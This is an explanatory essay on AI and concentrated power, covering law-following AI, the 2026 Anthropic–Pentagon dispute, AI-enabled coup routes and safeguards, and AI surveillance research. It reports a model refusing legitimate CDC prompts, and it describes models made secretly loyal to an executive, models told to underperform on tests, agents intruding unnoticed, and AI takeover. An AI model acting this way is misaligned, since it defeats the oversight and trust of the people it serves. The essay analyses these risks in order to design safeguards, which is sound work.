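Cullen O'Keefe and others proposed in 2025 that developers design advanced AI agents to follow the law. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) restates the proposal as designing agents that reject illegal actions even when those actions would serve the people they work for. The argument starts from the law of agency, which governs people who act on behalf of others. An employee whose boss asks for forged documents has a duty to refuse and may go to prison for complying. Agency law developed on the assumption that agents have this independent duty, which helps prevent employers from profiting by having others do harm for them. An AI agent can't go to prison, and if it also has no duty to refuse, anyone who wants to break the law can do so without finding a willing accomplice.

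Rulers who want to break the law need many accomplices, who can refuse to help. Automation removes those refusals, and the proposal would restore some of them. Customers may not demand it on their own. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) recalls a prediction that society would reject autonomous agents unless someone had a credible way to make them safe, and concludes that the prediction hasn't come true.

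One objection to law-following AI is that people in power can change the law. A president with an obedient legislature could legalize the detention of opponents, and law-following police machines would then help to detain them. This limits what the proposal can do, but legislators have to vote for a change in the law, judges often have to accept it, and the process usually happens in public. A ruler who has to change the law first depends on more people than one who can simply give an order. Law-following AI would therefore do the most good in countries with independent courts and legislatures, and very little in a dictatorship.

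Refusals can also interfere with legitimate government. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes a minor case in 2025, when a commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic worked with the agency to solve the problem. A similar delay during a battle could be much more serious. Armies function even though human soldiers also have a duty to refuse illegal orders, but soldiers rarely all reach the same conclusion at once, and copies of one model probably would. A mistaken refusal might then stop an entire force, and if the model mistakenly obeyed, nobody would be left to object. Buying military AI from several developers, as Forethought recommends, would reduce both dangers.

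Existing law may also be a poor guide to what AI systems should do. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) points out that some actions are harmless when people do them but harmful when AI does them at superhuman speed or scale. For example, a legislature that let police officers read protesters' public posts may never have considered a machine that reads everyone's posts every day. Many laws also depend on intent, a concept that is hard to apply to an AI system.

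Finally, for now it is mostly the developer who decides which interpretation of the law a model acts on. Companies that voters can't remove would then be setting public policy. A 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the US Defense Department was partly about this objection, although the limits were written into a contract, not into the model.

### Anthropic and the Defense Department

US defense and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. By March 2026 it was the only frontier model on the Defense Department's classified systems, according to AFP's *Anthropic takes Trump administration to court over Pentagon row* (2026). A special usage policy allowed the department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, to use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. In July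 2025, with these limits in place, the department signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million.

That fall, the department told Anthropic to remove every restriction and let it use Claude "for all lawful uses" ("all lawful purposes" in some accounts). Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but refused to drop those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous killing, given the consequences of a mistake. On surveillance, Anthropic said that AI made things possible that existing law "was not written to address". Amodei also offered to help the department move to another supplier. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into all the department's AI contracts.

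The department argued that elected leaders and their appointees should decide how the military fights, within the law, and that a supplier should not have a veto. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Amodei, complained that Anthropic's leaders had expected the department to call them in real time if it needed an exception to one of the limits. He also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation, which media reports identified as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on January 3. Amodei told the department that Anthropic had no objection to that use, but a commander who depends on a single supplier might reasonably worry that it would object to a later one.

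On February 24, Hegseth gave Amodei until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. Otherwise the department would designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the limits. These threats seem contradictory, since the first treats the company as too dangerous to use and the second treats it as essential. Anthropic refused on February 26. The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, with a six-month phase-out for the Defense Department and some others. Hegseth announced the designation and said military contractors could have no commercial dealings with Anthropic. AFP reported that no US company had publicly received this label before, and that the government usually reserves it for firms from adversary countries.

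OpenAI reached its own agreement with the department within hours. After critics said the deal gave military officials too much power without oversight, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to modify the contract to exclude domestic surveillance of Americans. Caitlin Kalinowski, a robotics manager at the company, resigned, objecting that it had announced the deal before defining its guardrails.

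Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9 because the department had relied on two statutes. On August 27, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim in the first case. Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against the company for its public criticism, and the Fifth Amendment by denying it advance notice and a hearing. She also held that Anthropic didn't meet the definition in the statute at issue, which concerns the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a national security system.

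The evidence behind the designation was thin. Michael had warned in a four-page memorandum that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behavior during a military operation. Anthropic presented evidence that it can't access, alter or shut down a model on the department's systems, and the government didn't rebut that evidence. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. On March 4, the day after the formal designation, Michael wrote "I think we are very close here" in an email to Amodei about their draft contract.

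Lin said the department didn't have to use Claude and could choose another supplier. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who had filed a brief for the government in the other case, still thought the ruling went too far. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) argued that Lin had given too little weight to the uncertainty created when the supplier of a critical AI system reserves control over lawful military uses.

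The second case went to the Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit, which ruled for the department two to one on September 25. It concerned a 2018 procurement law with a broader definition of supply chain risk. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes the majority's reasoning. Judge Gregory Katsas held that the law covers "any person" who might "manipulate" a product to deny its function, whatever the motive. He reasoned that Anthropic shapes Claude's behavior whenever it trains a new version, and that the department can't keep using old versions forever. Katsas also found that the department had excluded Anthropic for rejecting a contract term, not for its views on regulating AI.

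Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress meant the law to cover deliberate subversion by deceptive means, not a contractor's open enforcement of limits on use. Henderson warned that under the majority's reading, whoever replaced Anthropic would also have to accept the secretary's demands or risk being designated a threat. The trade group CCIA, which had supported Anthropic in court, shares this concern. In CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), Burke Kappler writes that the law is now "a potentially coercive mechanism for federal procurement".

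The two courts could both be right about their statutes, and the D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition. Their views of the government's motives are harder to reconcile. This may be partly because Lin was also judging the president's order and Hegseth's ban on all commercial dealings. Caution about a supplier might explain why the department would stop using Claude, but not why a company that sells boots to the army should have to stop using Claude for its accounts.

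On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued in its petition that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The case was still open in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought the full court would probably agree to rehear it, because it had reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018.

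Michael said in June that the department had completed about two-thirds of its transition to other suppliers, with OpenAI's models and Google's Gemini going onto classified networks, as MeriTalk reported. In September, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported that the rest of the classified work would soon move too.

### Who sets limits on the state

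Anthropic's two limits were promises by the department, and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and couldn't see how the department used Claude. Nobody in the dispute was relying on Claude to do what the generals in Bangladesh did and refuse an order.

Limits trained into the model itself would be harder to ignore, but they would also make the department's worry about control more serious. An army can read a developer's published rules, test the model against them and decide not to buy it. This distinguishes a model that refuses some orders because of those rules from one with a secret loyalty, though an army might see little difference between them. Michael's memorandum warned of "hidden biases or backdoors", which is a reasonable fear about any model that nobody fully understands, but not a reason to single out the company that had announced its limits in advance.

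The dispute also suggests that one supplier can't limit a state for long if the state has other suppliers. In March, Anthropic had the only frontier model on classified systems, about as strong a position as a company could hope for, and the department had largely replaced it by the fall. Several developers with the same limits would be much harder to replace. But a handful of companies would then decide which lawful operations the military could carry out with the best AI, which is what the department objected to.

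A legislature has a better claim to set these limits than a company or a defense secretary. Congress could pass a law on autonomous weapons and AI surveillance of Americans that applied to every supplier, and "all lawful uses" would then exclude whatever it prohibited. Without such a law, the phrase leaves the department to make the first judgment about what is lawful, and a supplier that wants stricter limits has to bargain for them. If the D.C. Circuit's ruling stands, the department can respond to a supplier that refuses its terms by designating it a security risk.

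## Seizure of power by a small group

Soldiers, officials and the public may refuse to go along with someone who tries to seize a government unlawfully. An AI-enabled coup is an illegitimate seizure of state power in which AI does work that used to need many human supporters. That work might include fighting, hacking, political planning or running the ministries afterwards.

Forethought considers heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI companies the people most likely to attempt an AI-enabled coup. Its report concerns AI that surpasses top human experts in the skills most useful for seizing power, and estimates that by 2030 a company could afford to run millions or billions of copies of it. Anyone who controlled a workforce of that size would have little need to recruit people. No existing AI can replace an army's soldiers, so the most dramatic kinds of coup are not yet possible.

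### Coups, backsliding and takeover by AI

In an ordinary coup, officers or other elites take power by force or the threat of force, and they have to recruit people who might report them. Forethought counts more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010. Coups have become less common in recent decades, and concern has shifted to backsliding, in which a head of state removes checks on their own power while working within the political system. Such a leader might fill the courts with allies and prosecute opponents selectively. Backsliding can end in a coup, for example if the leader dissolves the legislature. The boundary between the two is blurry, but one test is whether anyone could still lawfully remove the leader.

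In a takeover by AI itself, the systems pursue goals that nobody chose for them, and no person ends up in charge. This can be hard to distinguish from a coup as it happens. AI Futures Project's *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world*, an October 2025 scenario by Alex Kastner, points out that a chief executive seizing power with loyal AI would look the same from outside as one being used by AI that meant to turn on them later. Even the plotter might not be able to tell the difference. In the LessWrong discussion of Forethought's summary of its report, one commenter adds that a plotter can't easily have people monitor the AI, because most people would oppose the plot. An attempted coup would therefore make it much easier for misaligned AI to take power. This risk ought to deter a careful plotter, though perhaps not a reckless one.

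### How many people a coup needs

Coup plotters need soldiers to occupy buildings, officers to pass on orders and officials to keep the country running afterwards. Any of these people can refuse, as the generals in Bangladesh did, or warn the government. Coup attempts are rare in mature democracies. Forethought argues that this is because soldiers there are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too.

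Coups have nevertheless succeeded with just a few battalions, according to Forethought, when the plotters could prevent other forces from intervening. A battalion usually has several hundred soldiers, so a couple of thousand people might be enough in an army many times that size. Plotters often keep the rest of the army from intervening by making their success look inevitable.

A coup can succeed even if nearly everyone in the army dislikes it, because officers who expect it to succeed have a reason to stand aside. Suppose a colonel loses 10 by resisting a coup that succeeds, and 5 by standing aside from a coup that fails. If the colonel thinks the coup will succeed with probability *p*, the expected loss is 10*p* from resisting and 5(1 − *p*) from standing aside. Resisting is the better choice only if *p* is below one third. Colonels who care mainly about themselves will stand aside once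 they put the plotters' chances higher than that, which makes the coup even more likely to succeed.

Plotters could use AI-controlled machines in place of the few battalions a coup would need. They could also use AI to control the information that officers receive, which could persuade everyone else that resistance was pointless.

### Exclusive access

If everyone had equally good AI, a plotter's opponents could use theirs to uncover the plot and resist it. Forethought is therefore particularly worried about exclusive access, where only a few people can use capabilities far beyond everyone else's. This could happen if fewer organizations develop the best AI, if fewer people inside them can use it, or both.

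Rising costs could reduce the number of leading projects. Forethought cites an estimate that the largest training run will cost over a billion dollars by the start of 2027. It also compares frontier AI to a natural monopoly, because developing a model is expensive but serving another customer is cheap. A government might also merge the leading projects to protect them from spies. A project that got far enough ahead could extend its lead by buying more chips, lobbying for restrictions on its competitors or even sabotaging them.

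No single company has pulled far ahead of the others yet. As of April 2025, only Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had ever led the rankings on GPQA Diamond, a difficult science test, and the strongest public models still come from these three. In June 2026, Cotra (2026) observed in *Could a company overpower nations?* that they had stayed within a few months of each other for the previous couple of years. In November, Mowshowitz (2026) reported in *AI #195* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra matched Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on one index of capabilities and was three points behind on another.

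Cotra worries that a lead of a few months could come to matter much more. If two companies are three months apart and AI makes research ten times faster at both, the leader's three-month lead will equal what used to be thirty months of progress. There is some evidence of acceleration. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes a report suggesting that AI has dramatically sped up AI development at Anthropic, and similar but less alarming evidence from OpenAI.

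Access to models inside an AI project could narrow for reasons that seem sensible at the time. As models become more dangerous, a company may stop most of its employees from using the most powerful versions. Its chief executive could still demand unmonitored access, citing productivity, and a head of state could do the same, citing national security. Many researchers now need access to do their jobs, but they would no longer need it if AI did the research. Forethought adds that the remaining insiders could hide their models' capabilities, perhaps by instructing a model to do badly on tests.

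As of late 2026, AI companies have capabilities that the public lacks. In October, Google announced Gemini 4 Carbon, which led a benchmark index, before anyone outside the company could use it. Mowshowitz (2026) complained about this in *AI #192*. Anthropic judged its Claude Mythos model too dangerous for general release and gave it to selected organizations, including Apple and JPMorgan Chase, so that they could strengthen their defenses first.

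*AI #197* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes joint statements from December in which US agencies and eight technology companies urged a rapid move to new cryptography. Anthropic and OpenAI then announced that each had used unreleased models to find weaknesses in some of the cryptography that now protects the internet. They had told the US government before the public. For a time, a few companies and officials knew of weaknesses in cryptography that everyone else relied on. But two rivals had found weaknesses separately, and both disclosed them. This is a long way from a few executives secretly having capabilities that their employees, their competitors and the government know nothing about.

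### Routes to a coup

Three of the routes that Forethought describes start from an army that already uses autonomous machines widely. The simplest is a flawed command structure, in which the machines obey one person even when the orders are illegal. Current military AI follows instructions, and human operators are responsible for keeping those instructions legal. To prevent a coup, autonomous machines would sometimes have to refuse an order even when a military leader insisted it was legal, and officers may be reluctant to trust machines with that judgment. A leader might also use AI to devise legal arguments that the machines would accept.

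Military machines with a secret loyalty would obey someone outside the chain of command, most likely an executive at the company that developed their AI. An army would test the machines before buying them, but the company's earlier AI systems may already have passed the loyalty on to them. If one company is far ahead of the rest, it may be the only one with enough expertise to check its systems for secret loyalties.

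Kastner's scenario follows this route and contains no visible coup. The chief executive of a fictional company, OpenBrain, fears that the government will push him aside. He has access to an AI model that never refuses a request and keeps no logs, and he orders it to make the company's next generation of AI secretly loyal to him. The president later creates an oversight committee and takes away the executive's special access, but by then the systems are loyal to the executive and pass that loyalty on to their successors. On the AI's advice, the government also gives OpenBrain its rivals' computing power. The AI has left weaknesses in the army's weapons, but the executive never needs to use them. He replaces the president's advisers one by one and rules in secret, with the president as a figurehead.

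An attacker with much better cyber capabilities than everyone else might be able to take over military machines built to obey legitimate authorities. Forethought argues that someone could compromise enough of them at once, though this may seem implausible, because one project's AI might design most of an army's systems and reuse the same software, giving them the same weaknesses. In one hypothetical case, only a president and a few officials have access to the best cyber capabilities. When the legislature opposes him, the president disables some of the army's machines and uses the rest to impose martial law.

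A small group could build a private force even if the army had automated nothing. Raising a private army has always taken many people and a lot of time, so governments have been able to notice and stop it. If AI could design weapons and run factories without human workers, far fewer people could report the build-up. A head of state might misuse procurement to create a personal guard. A company might acquire a large industrial base for ordinary commercial reasons, then convert it to weapons production when the government threatened to break the company up.

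Finally, AI could help with a conventional coup or democratic backsliding, neither of which requires robots. Governments often have legal powers that they lack the staff to use fully, and cheap AI labor would let a leader enforce neglected laws against opponents. In *The Unitary Artificial Executive*, Rozenshtein (2025) argues that human limitations constrained earlier expansions of presidential power and that AI removes those constraints. Leaders could also use obedient AI to replace officials whose job is to check them, such as electoral commission staff.

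Military plotters might use AI to influence other officers. In another of Forethought's scenarios, most officers rely on the same AI system for strategic advice, and a few conspirators gain control of it. They use it to tell all the officers at once that the coup has broad support and has effectively succeeded. This raises every colonel's estimate of *p* in the earlier calculation, even though the conspirators have no more soldiers than before.

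This route is probably the nearest, because leaders could begin it with AI not much better than today's. It is also the hardest to recognize. Rose Hadshar, who co-wrote Forethought's report, told Zershaaneh Qureshi in an interview that power could become extremely concentrated without any coup. Checks and balances evolved over centuries to work at human speed, and Hadshar thinks it is unclear whether they will work against a vast and very fast AI workforce.

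### How likely is it?

*Paths to extreme power concentration*, by the pseudonymous author nonplus (2026), estimates a roughly 23 percent chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future. The estimate assumes that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, arrives this century, and that developers solve alignment, so that AI systems reliably do what the people controlling them intend. More than half of the risk involves a head of government. Routes that involve only the leader of an AI company add up to about 8 percent.

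The result depends heavily on the assumptions. If superintelligence has a 50 percent chance of arriving this century, and alignment has a 50 percent chance of being solved if it does, the probability of the whole sequence is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.23, or about 6 percent. The figure for company leaders falls to 2 percent. Probabilities of 90 and 80 percent for the two assumptions would give about 17 percent overall. These figures leave out cases in which an assumption fails, such as a coup with weaker AI, so they are not the total probability of such a takeover. A low figure based on doubt that alignment will be solved is little reassurance, since misaligned AI might take over instead.

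These figures are also not estimates of the risk of a coup. One of the two largest routes is an autocracy overtaking the democracies in AI, and its ruler would already control a state. The other is a democratic head of government teaming up with a leading AI company. Conversely, an AI-enabled coup in a small country could be a disaster for its people without giving anyone control of humanity's future.

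Team members at AI Futures Project, which published Kastner's scenario, guess that the probability of a chief executive using AI to become dictator is between 2 and 20 percent, assuming AI itself doesn't take over. The team thinks the probability would be higher if small groups were included. If an AI takeover had a 50 percent chance, the overall range would be 1 to 10 percent. The 8 percent estimate by nonplus lies within the original range, but it has different conditions and describes a somewhat different outcome, so the agreement is only weak evidence for either estimate.

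All of these numbers are largely intuitions, and nobody has past cases to check them against. Nonplus describes its estimates as a mixture of gut estimates and a simple model whose inputs are also gut estimates. The highest guess at AI Futures Project is ten times the lowest, even though the colleagues who made them worked from similar assumptions.

A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* is more skeptical, guessing that subtle political manipulation by secretly loyal AI would raise the odds of a chief executive becoming the world's effective dictator at most tenfold, for example from one to a thousand to about one to a hundred. The commenter has low confidence in this guess, which depends on how much AI can influence politics through means such as changing social media algorithms. The estimates may be more useful for comparing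 routes to power than for deciding how worried to be, and the comparison suggests that safeguards aimed only at AI companies would miss most of the danger.

### Could governments, rivals or factories stop it?

Company leaders are fairly unlikely to seize power, according to nonplus, mainly because their own government would probably notice the company's growing power and could act against it. AI Futures Project agrees that a government that is concerned enough should be able to stop insiders from making AI loyal to themselves, and thinks this would be considerably easier than preventing misalignment. When Anthropic refused the US government's terms, the government acted against the company within a day.

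*By strong default ASI will end liberal democracy* rejects this reassurance. Its scenario has the head of a superintelligence program at DARPA, the US military's research agency, decide to seize power, and it argues that whoever controls superintelligence can defeat any opposition. That may be true of someone who already has superintelligence and the means to use it against an army. But before a developer reaches that point, police can still arrest its executives and officials can still cut off its electricity. So whether a government can stop a company depends on whether it notices in time and whether it has come to rely on the company for its own defense.

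A strong government does not prevent its own leader from seizing power. Stead and Hobbs use the term "asymmetric advantage" for cases where someone combines AI with another source of strength, such as a government using its security services and AI to repress its citizens. A president who already commands the police may not need better AI than everyone else. This helps explain why nonplus estimates that most of the risk comes from heads of government.

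Close competition between AI companies is another reason for doubt. Kastner's scenario assumes that one company and one country have a commanding lead, and AI Futures Project accepts that a small group would find it harder to act alone if several teams stayed close in capability. The teams have stayed close so far, but this protection would disappear if a government merged the leading projects or took control of all of them. A reader of Cotra's essay thought partial or full nationalization was much more likely than a company overpowering the state.

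Physical force also takes time to build. However good the designs are, it needs factories, materials and energy, and large factories are hard to hide. Forethought cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs about $18 an hour to run and that mass production could bring this below $1, but robots that can match people at all physical tasks don't exist yet. This is quite a strong reason to doubt that a private group could build its own force. It is a much weaker reason to doubt that someone could take over machines the state has already paid for, and it hardly applies to a leader who uses AI to win elections, harass opponents and weaken the courts.

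### Safeguards against a coup

Forethought argues that safeguards could help even if a leader intent on seizing power could remove or get around them, because many people would seize power only if an easy opportunity came along, and safeguards could prevent such opportunities. It also thinks that powerful people have reason to agree on safeguards now, while none of them knows who will be in a position to attempt a coup. In an email that came out in the lawsuit between Elon Musk and Sam Altman, OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever set a small precedent by arguing against creating "a structure where you could become a dictator if you chose to".

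Sharing access to AI would address the problem most directly. Forethought recommends making AI's general intellectual and strategic abilities available to the public, or at least to many people within the company, its auditors, the executive branch and the legislature. Cotra proposes requiring companies to sell any model they use internally. But a model that can plan a legal defense against an overreaching president may also be able to attack a power grid, and Cotra's rule would make both abilities available to buyers.

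It would probably be better to share AI's political, legal and strategic help widely and to restrict its help with weapons design and advanced hacking to several institutions that can watch one another. If a legislature is one of them, the opposition needs access too, or the safeguard will fail when the president's party has a majority. Anthropic shared Mythos's defensive capabilities outside the company without a public release, but it chose who received them. Keeping several companies at the same level would also disperse power, but Cotra warns that a tighter race leaves developers less time to make their models safe.

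Disclosing internal capabilities is less burdensome. When Forethought wrote in April 2025, nothing required companies to disclose to the public what their internally deployed models could do. Progress since then has been uneven. On September 29, 2026, company executives and President Trump signed a "morally binding" commitment at the White House. Görgen (2026), in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*, points out that the commitment leaves audits to the companies' own boards and names no public authority to receive reports.

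In October, a body called the Super Intelligence Force asked Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Anthropic, to set up a system for reporting incidents, according to *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026). California's November proposals go further and include independent monitors inside AI companies, Hashim and colleagues report. Monitors could see who was using the most powerful models and for what, which a list of incidents might not reveal. They would be especially useful if companies' own monitoring is poor. OpenAI has confirmed that its agents accessed websites of two US government agencies in mid-2026, and Görgen says the company did not notice the intrusion.

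AI companies should report to the legislature, including the opposition, as well as to the executive branch. Only legislators with the necessary clearance should see secret details. If companies report only to the executive branch, a president learns which capabilities exist and which company to approach, while the legislature and the courts learn nothing. One commenter on Forethought's summary worried that leaders might respond to the danger of a coup by putting their own allies in charge of AI companies.

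Buying military AI from several independent suppliers would make it harder for a hidden loyalty or software weakness in one company's AI to affect a whole army. The Defense Department's move from Anthropic to OpenAI and Google suggests that switching suppliers is practical, although the department had other reasons for the change. An army might still prefer to buy everything from one company if that company's AI were much better than the rest.

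Having several suppliers also wouldn't be enough. Suppose three companies each supply a third of an army's machines, and one company's machines are secretly loyal to a plotter. The plotter then controls a third of the force and will succeed if the other two thirds stand aside. To stop the plotter, the rest of the army needs commanders who are free to intervene, and orders and communications that the plotter can't control. Having several suppliers also doesn't help if all their machines obey the same president. Forethought therefore recommends that no single person be able to direct enough military AI to stage a coup, and that orders pass through several officials or need approval from several senior ones, perhaps with a judge who can veto them. These arrangements would slow some decisions in wartime, so an army might reserve the strictest of them for operations inside its own country.

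## Surveillance and repression

A government that wants to stop its opponents before they organize has to find them, which used to take many people. In 1989, East Germany's Ministry for State Security, the Stasi, had about 90,000 staff and 190,000 informants in a country of 16 million, or roughly one for every 57 inhabitants. The state had to recruit, supervise and trust each of them, and any of them could lie, quit or warn a friend.

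### The cost of reading everything

Surveillance involves collecting information, making sense of it and acting on it. In East Germany, people did nearly all of this work. Informants reported on colleagues and neighbors, staff opened letters and listened to phone calls, and officers decided whom to question, threaten or arrest. Phones, cameras and online payments made information easy to collect well before recent advances in AI, but people still had to read the messages and watch the footage. AI reduces the number of people needed for that work.

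Suppose a government could obtain every message in a country the size of East Germany, and that each person sends and receives 3,000 tokens of text a day. (Tokens are the units in which AI companies charge for text, and 3,000 of them come to about 2,250 English words.) The yearly cost of having an AI model read everything is the population × tokens per day × 365 × the price per token. Anthropic priced its small model Claude Haiku 4.5 at $1 per million tokens of input when it released the model in October 2025. At that price the cost is

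16,000,000 × 3,000 × 365 × $0.000001 ≈ $17.5 million a year,

or about $1.10 per person. A 50-token note on every person every day, at $5 per million tokens of output, would add about $1.5 million. By comparison, 90,000 staff on $30,000 a year would cost $2.7 billion, about 140 times as much. The calculation leaves out the cost of obtaining and storing the messages, but even a price ten times higher wouldn't put this out of reach for most governments.

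A model that reads everyone's messages can still wrongly flag many people. Suppose that in a population of 16 million, one person in 10,000 is organizing against the government, and the model flags 90 percent of organizers and 1 percent of everyone else. It will flag 1,440 organizers and about 160,000 other people, so fewer than one in a hundred flagged people will be organizers. A second, more expensive model could reread the flagged people's messages for a few dollars per person, which would reduce the errors. A government might also not care much about mistakes, and if it wants to frighten people, punishing some who did nothing may even help.

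Governments have already begun to use commercial models for surveillance. In Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026), Anthropic's Jacob Klein says that a single official or contractor can now automate work that used to take a team of analysts. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including one that appeared to come from China and serve its government. Human Rights in China's *HRIC Digital Rights Report* (2026) summarizes the case. The operators had Claude write dossiers and daily reports on Catholic cardinals, the Presbyterian Church in Taiwan, Tibetan organizations and followers of the Falun Gong movement. They collected birth dates, immigration dates, social media accounts and floor plans of religious buildings.

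Anthropic banned the accounts, but a ban doesn't necessarily end an operation. Klein said some operators had moved to open-source models when Anthropic's safeguards hindered them. All the surveillance cases involved Claude's Haiku, Sonnet or Opus models, not the more powerful Fable and Mythos models, so the work doesn't require the best AI available. OpenAI also banned accounts that seemed to be trying to build tools for large-scale social media monitoring, but judged that they belonged to individual users and didn't reflect adoption by whole institutions. It is hard to tell how common AI-assisted surveillance is, partly because an agency that ran an open-weight model on its own computers would not appear in either company's reports.

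Acting on information still takes labor. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) quotes OpenAI's description of Chinese law enforcement's campaign against dissent as "large-scale, resource-intensive and sustained". Software can delete a post or block a bank card, but police officers have to make arrests and guards have to run prisons. AI therefore replaces the people who monitor communications sooner than the people who use force. This weakens one of the checks that Sharp described, because analysts who sympathize with the opposition can no longer deliberately lose files, though police officers can still refuse to make arrests.

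### Facial recognition and unrest in China

In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Beraja, Kao and colleagues produced the first causal evidence that AI helps an autocracy control its population. They studied facial recognition in China, using a database of news reports to identify 9,267 episodes of local unrest between 2014 and 2020, including protests, public demands and threats. They combined these with data on nearly three million government contracts, including 28,023 in which public security agencies, such as local police departments, bought from facial-recognition firms. In one 2018 contract, a city police department in Heilongjiang ordered a system that would cover at least 30 million people.

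Unrest leads the police to buy AI. When unrest in a prefecture (an administrative area usually centered on a city) rose by one standard deviation, its purchases of police AI rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. Places with a lot of police AI might therefore have more unrest than others even if AI suppresses it, so a simple comparison between places can't show whether it does.

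Beraja and colleagues avoided this problem by using the weather, which affects how likely people are to gather but which nobody chooses. They used an algorithm to select the conditions that best predicted unrest from 18 weather variables, their combinations, and whether unrest was occurring elsewhere in China on the same day. They then tested whether weather that favors unrest led to less of it in prefectures that had already bought more police AI.

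It did. With every variable in standard deviations from its average, their baseline estimate comes to

effect of favorable weather on unrest = 0.92 − 0.23 × (stock of police AI).

In a prefecture with an average stock of AI, an increase of one standard deviation in favorable weather raised unrest by 0.92. In a prefecture with one standard deviation more AI, the same increase raised unrest by 0.69, a quarter less. When police had bought AI together with high-resolution cameras, the reduction was more than half. Cameras alone had no such effect, which fits the idea that the footage mattered only when AI could analyze it. Police departments that bought AI also hired fewer officers a year later, and more of the new recruits did desk work instead of patrols.

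The researchers used a placebo test to check whether the result could be due to richer or better-run places both buying AI and having less unrest. AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, had no significant effect on how unrest responded to the weather. Past unrest and the career incentives of local leaders didn't explain the result either.

The evidence is good but not conclusive. The estimate of 0.23 has a standard error of 0.12, and the difference between it and the placebo estimate of 0.04 might partly reflect chance. The police also chose where to buy AI, so only the weather was random. The unrest data came from news reports, and a police force with better surveillance may be better at keeping protests out of the news. Beraja and colleagues reply that Chinese censors generally did not target reports of local unrest, and that they found similar effects for more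 and less sensitive kinds of event. This makes censorship a less likely explanation for the results from the 2010s, though censorship would be a more serious problem for a study of 2026.

They also found that repression helped the AI industry. Firms produced about ten more software products, or 48.6 percent more, in the two years after winning a first police contract from a place with recent unrest. The gains included commercial software, probably in part because the contracts gave firms access to police data for training their algorithms. These firms also became about three times as likely to start exporting. Autocrats who buy AI to maintain control may therefore help fund better AI, which in turn gives them more control.

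Beraja and colleagues don't think that AI is yet the main source of China's political stability, or that repression is the main source of its progress in AI. Their result concerns the additional unrest that comes with favorable weather, which may be easier to deter than protest by people who have lost their savings or land.

### Selling surveillance abroad

If police contracts make firms better at surveillance, the effects may spread to other countries. *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, by Beraja, Kao and colleagues, covers 1,636 international deals for surveillance AI between 2008 and 2021. In the 2025 version, China is the largest exporter with 250 deals, and the United States is second with 215. Of the hundred largest economies, 83 bought from China and 57 from the United States.

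China's surveillance AI deals were split almost equally between mature democracies and other countries. Its exports of other advanced technologies, such as robotics, favored neither group. But relative to those exports, its surveillance AI was about 22 percentage points more likely to go to an autocracy or weak democracy than to a mature democracy. American exports showed no such tendency. Neither Chinese aid to the buyers nor a few American companies' self-imposed export bans explained the pattern.

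An autocracy or weak democracy was about 7 to 10 percentage points more likely to buy surveillance AI from China in a year when its unrest was one standard deviation higher. Mature democracies didn't respond to unrest this way. Purchases of surveillance AI from the United States didn't rise with unrest, but purchases of Chinese weapons did, which suggests that some governments bought Chinese surveillance AI and weapons for the same reason.

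The effects of the purchases are much less clear. Countries that bought more Chinese surveillance AI during unrest also saw a larger decline in the quality of their elections. But Beraja and colleagues don't claim that the AI caused the decline, since a ruler who intends to tighten control might both buy AI and rig elections. Purchases from the United States were associated with a similar though less certain decline, so the buyer may matter more than the country supplying the technology.

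They also report that only 1 of 21 countries with above-median purchases during unrest became a consolidated democracy, compared with 5 of 23 with lower purchases. This difference is suggestive at best, because a gap at least this large in the same direction would occur about one time in nine if purchases made no difference and the six cases fell at random.

### Protest under surveillance

Protest has continued in China despite this technology. In *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence*, a comment for the Peace Research Institute Oslo, Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues (2026) argue that surveillance makes organizing harder but doesn't remove the grievances that lead people to protest. Protests against pandemic lockdowns spread across China in 2022 despite heavy censorship and surveillance, and by the end some protesters were directly criticizing the central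 leadership. Carrozza and colleagues add that AI is only one part of China's system, which also relies on neighborhood committees, local officials and community police.

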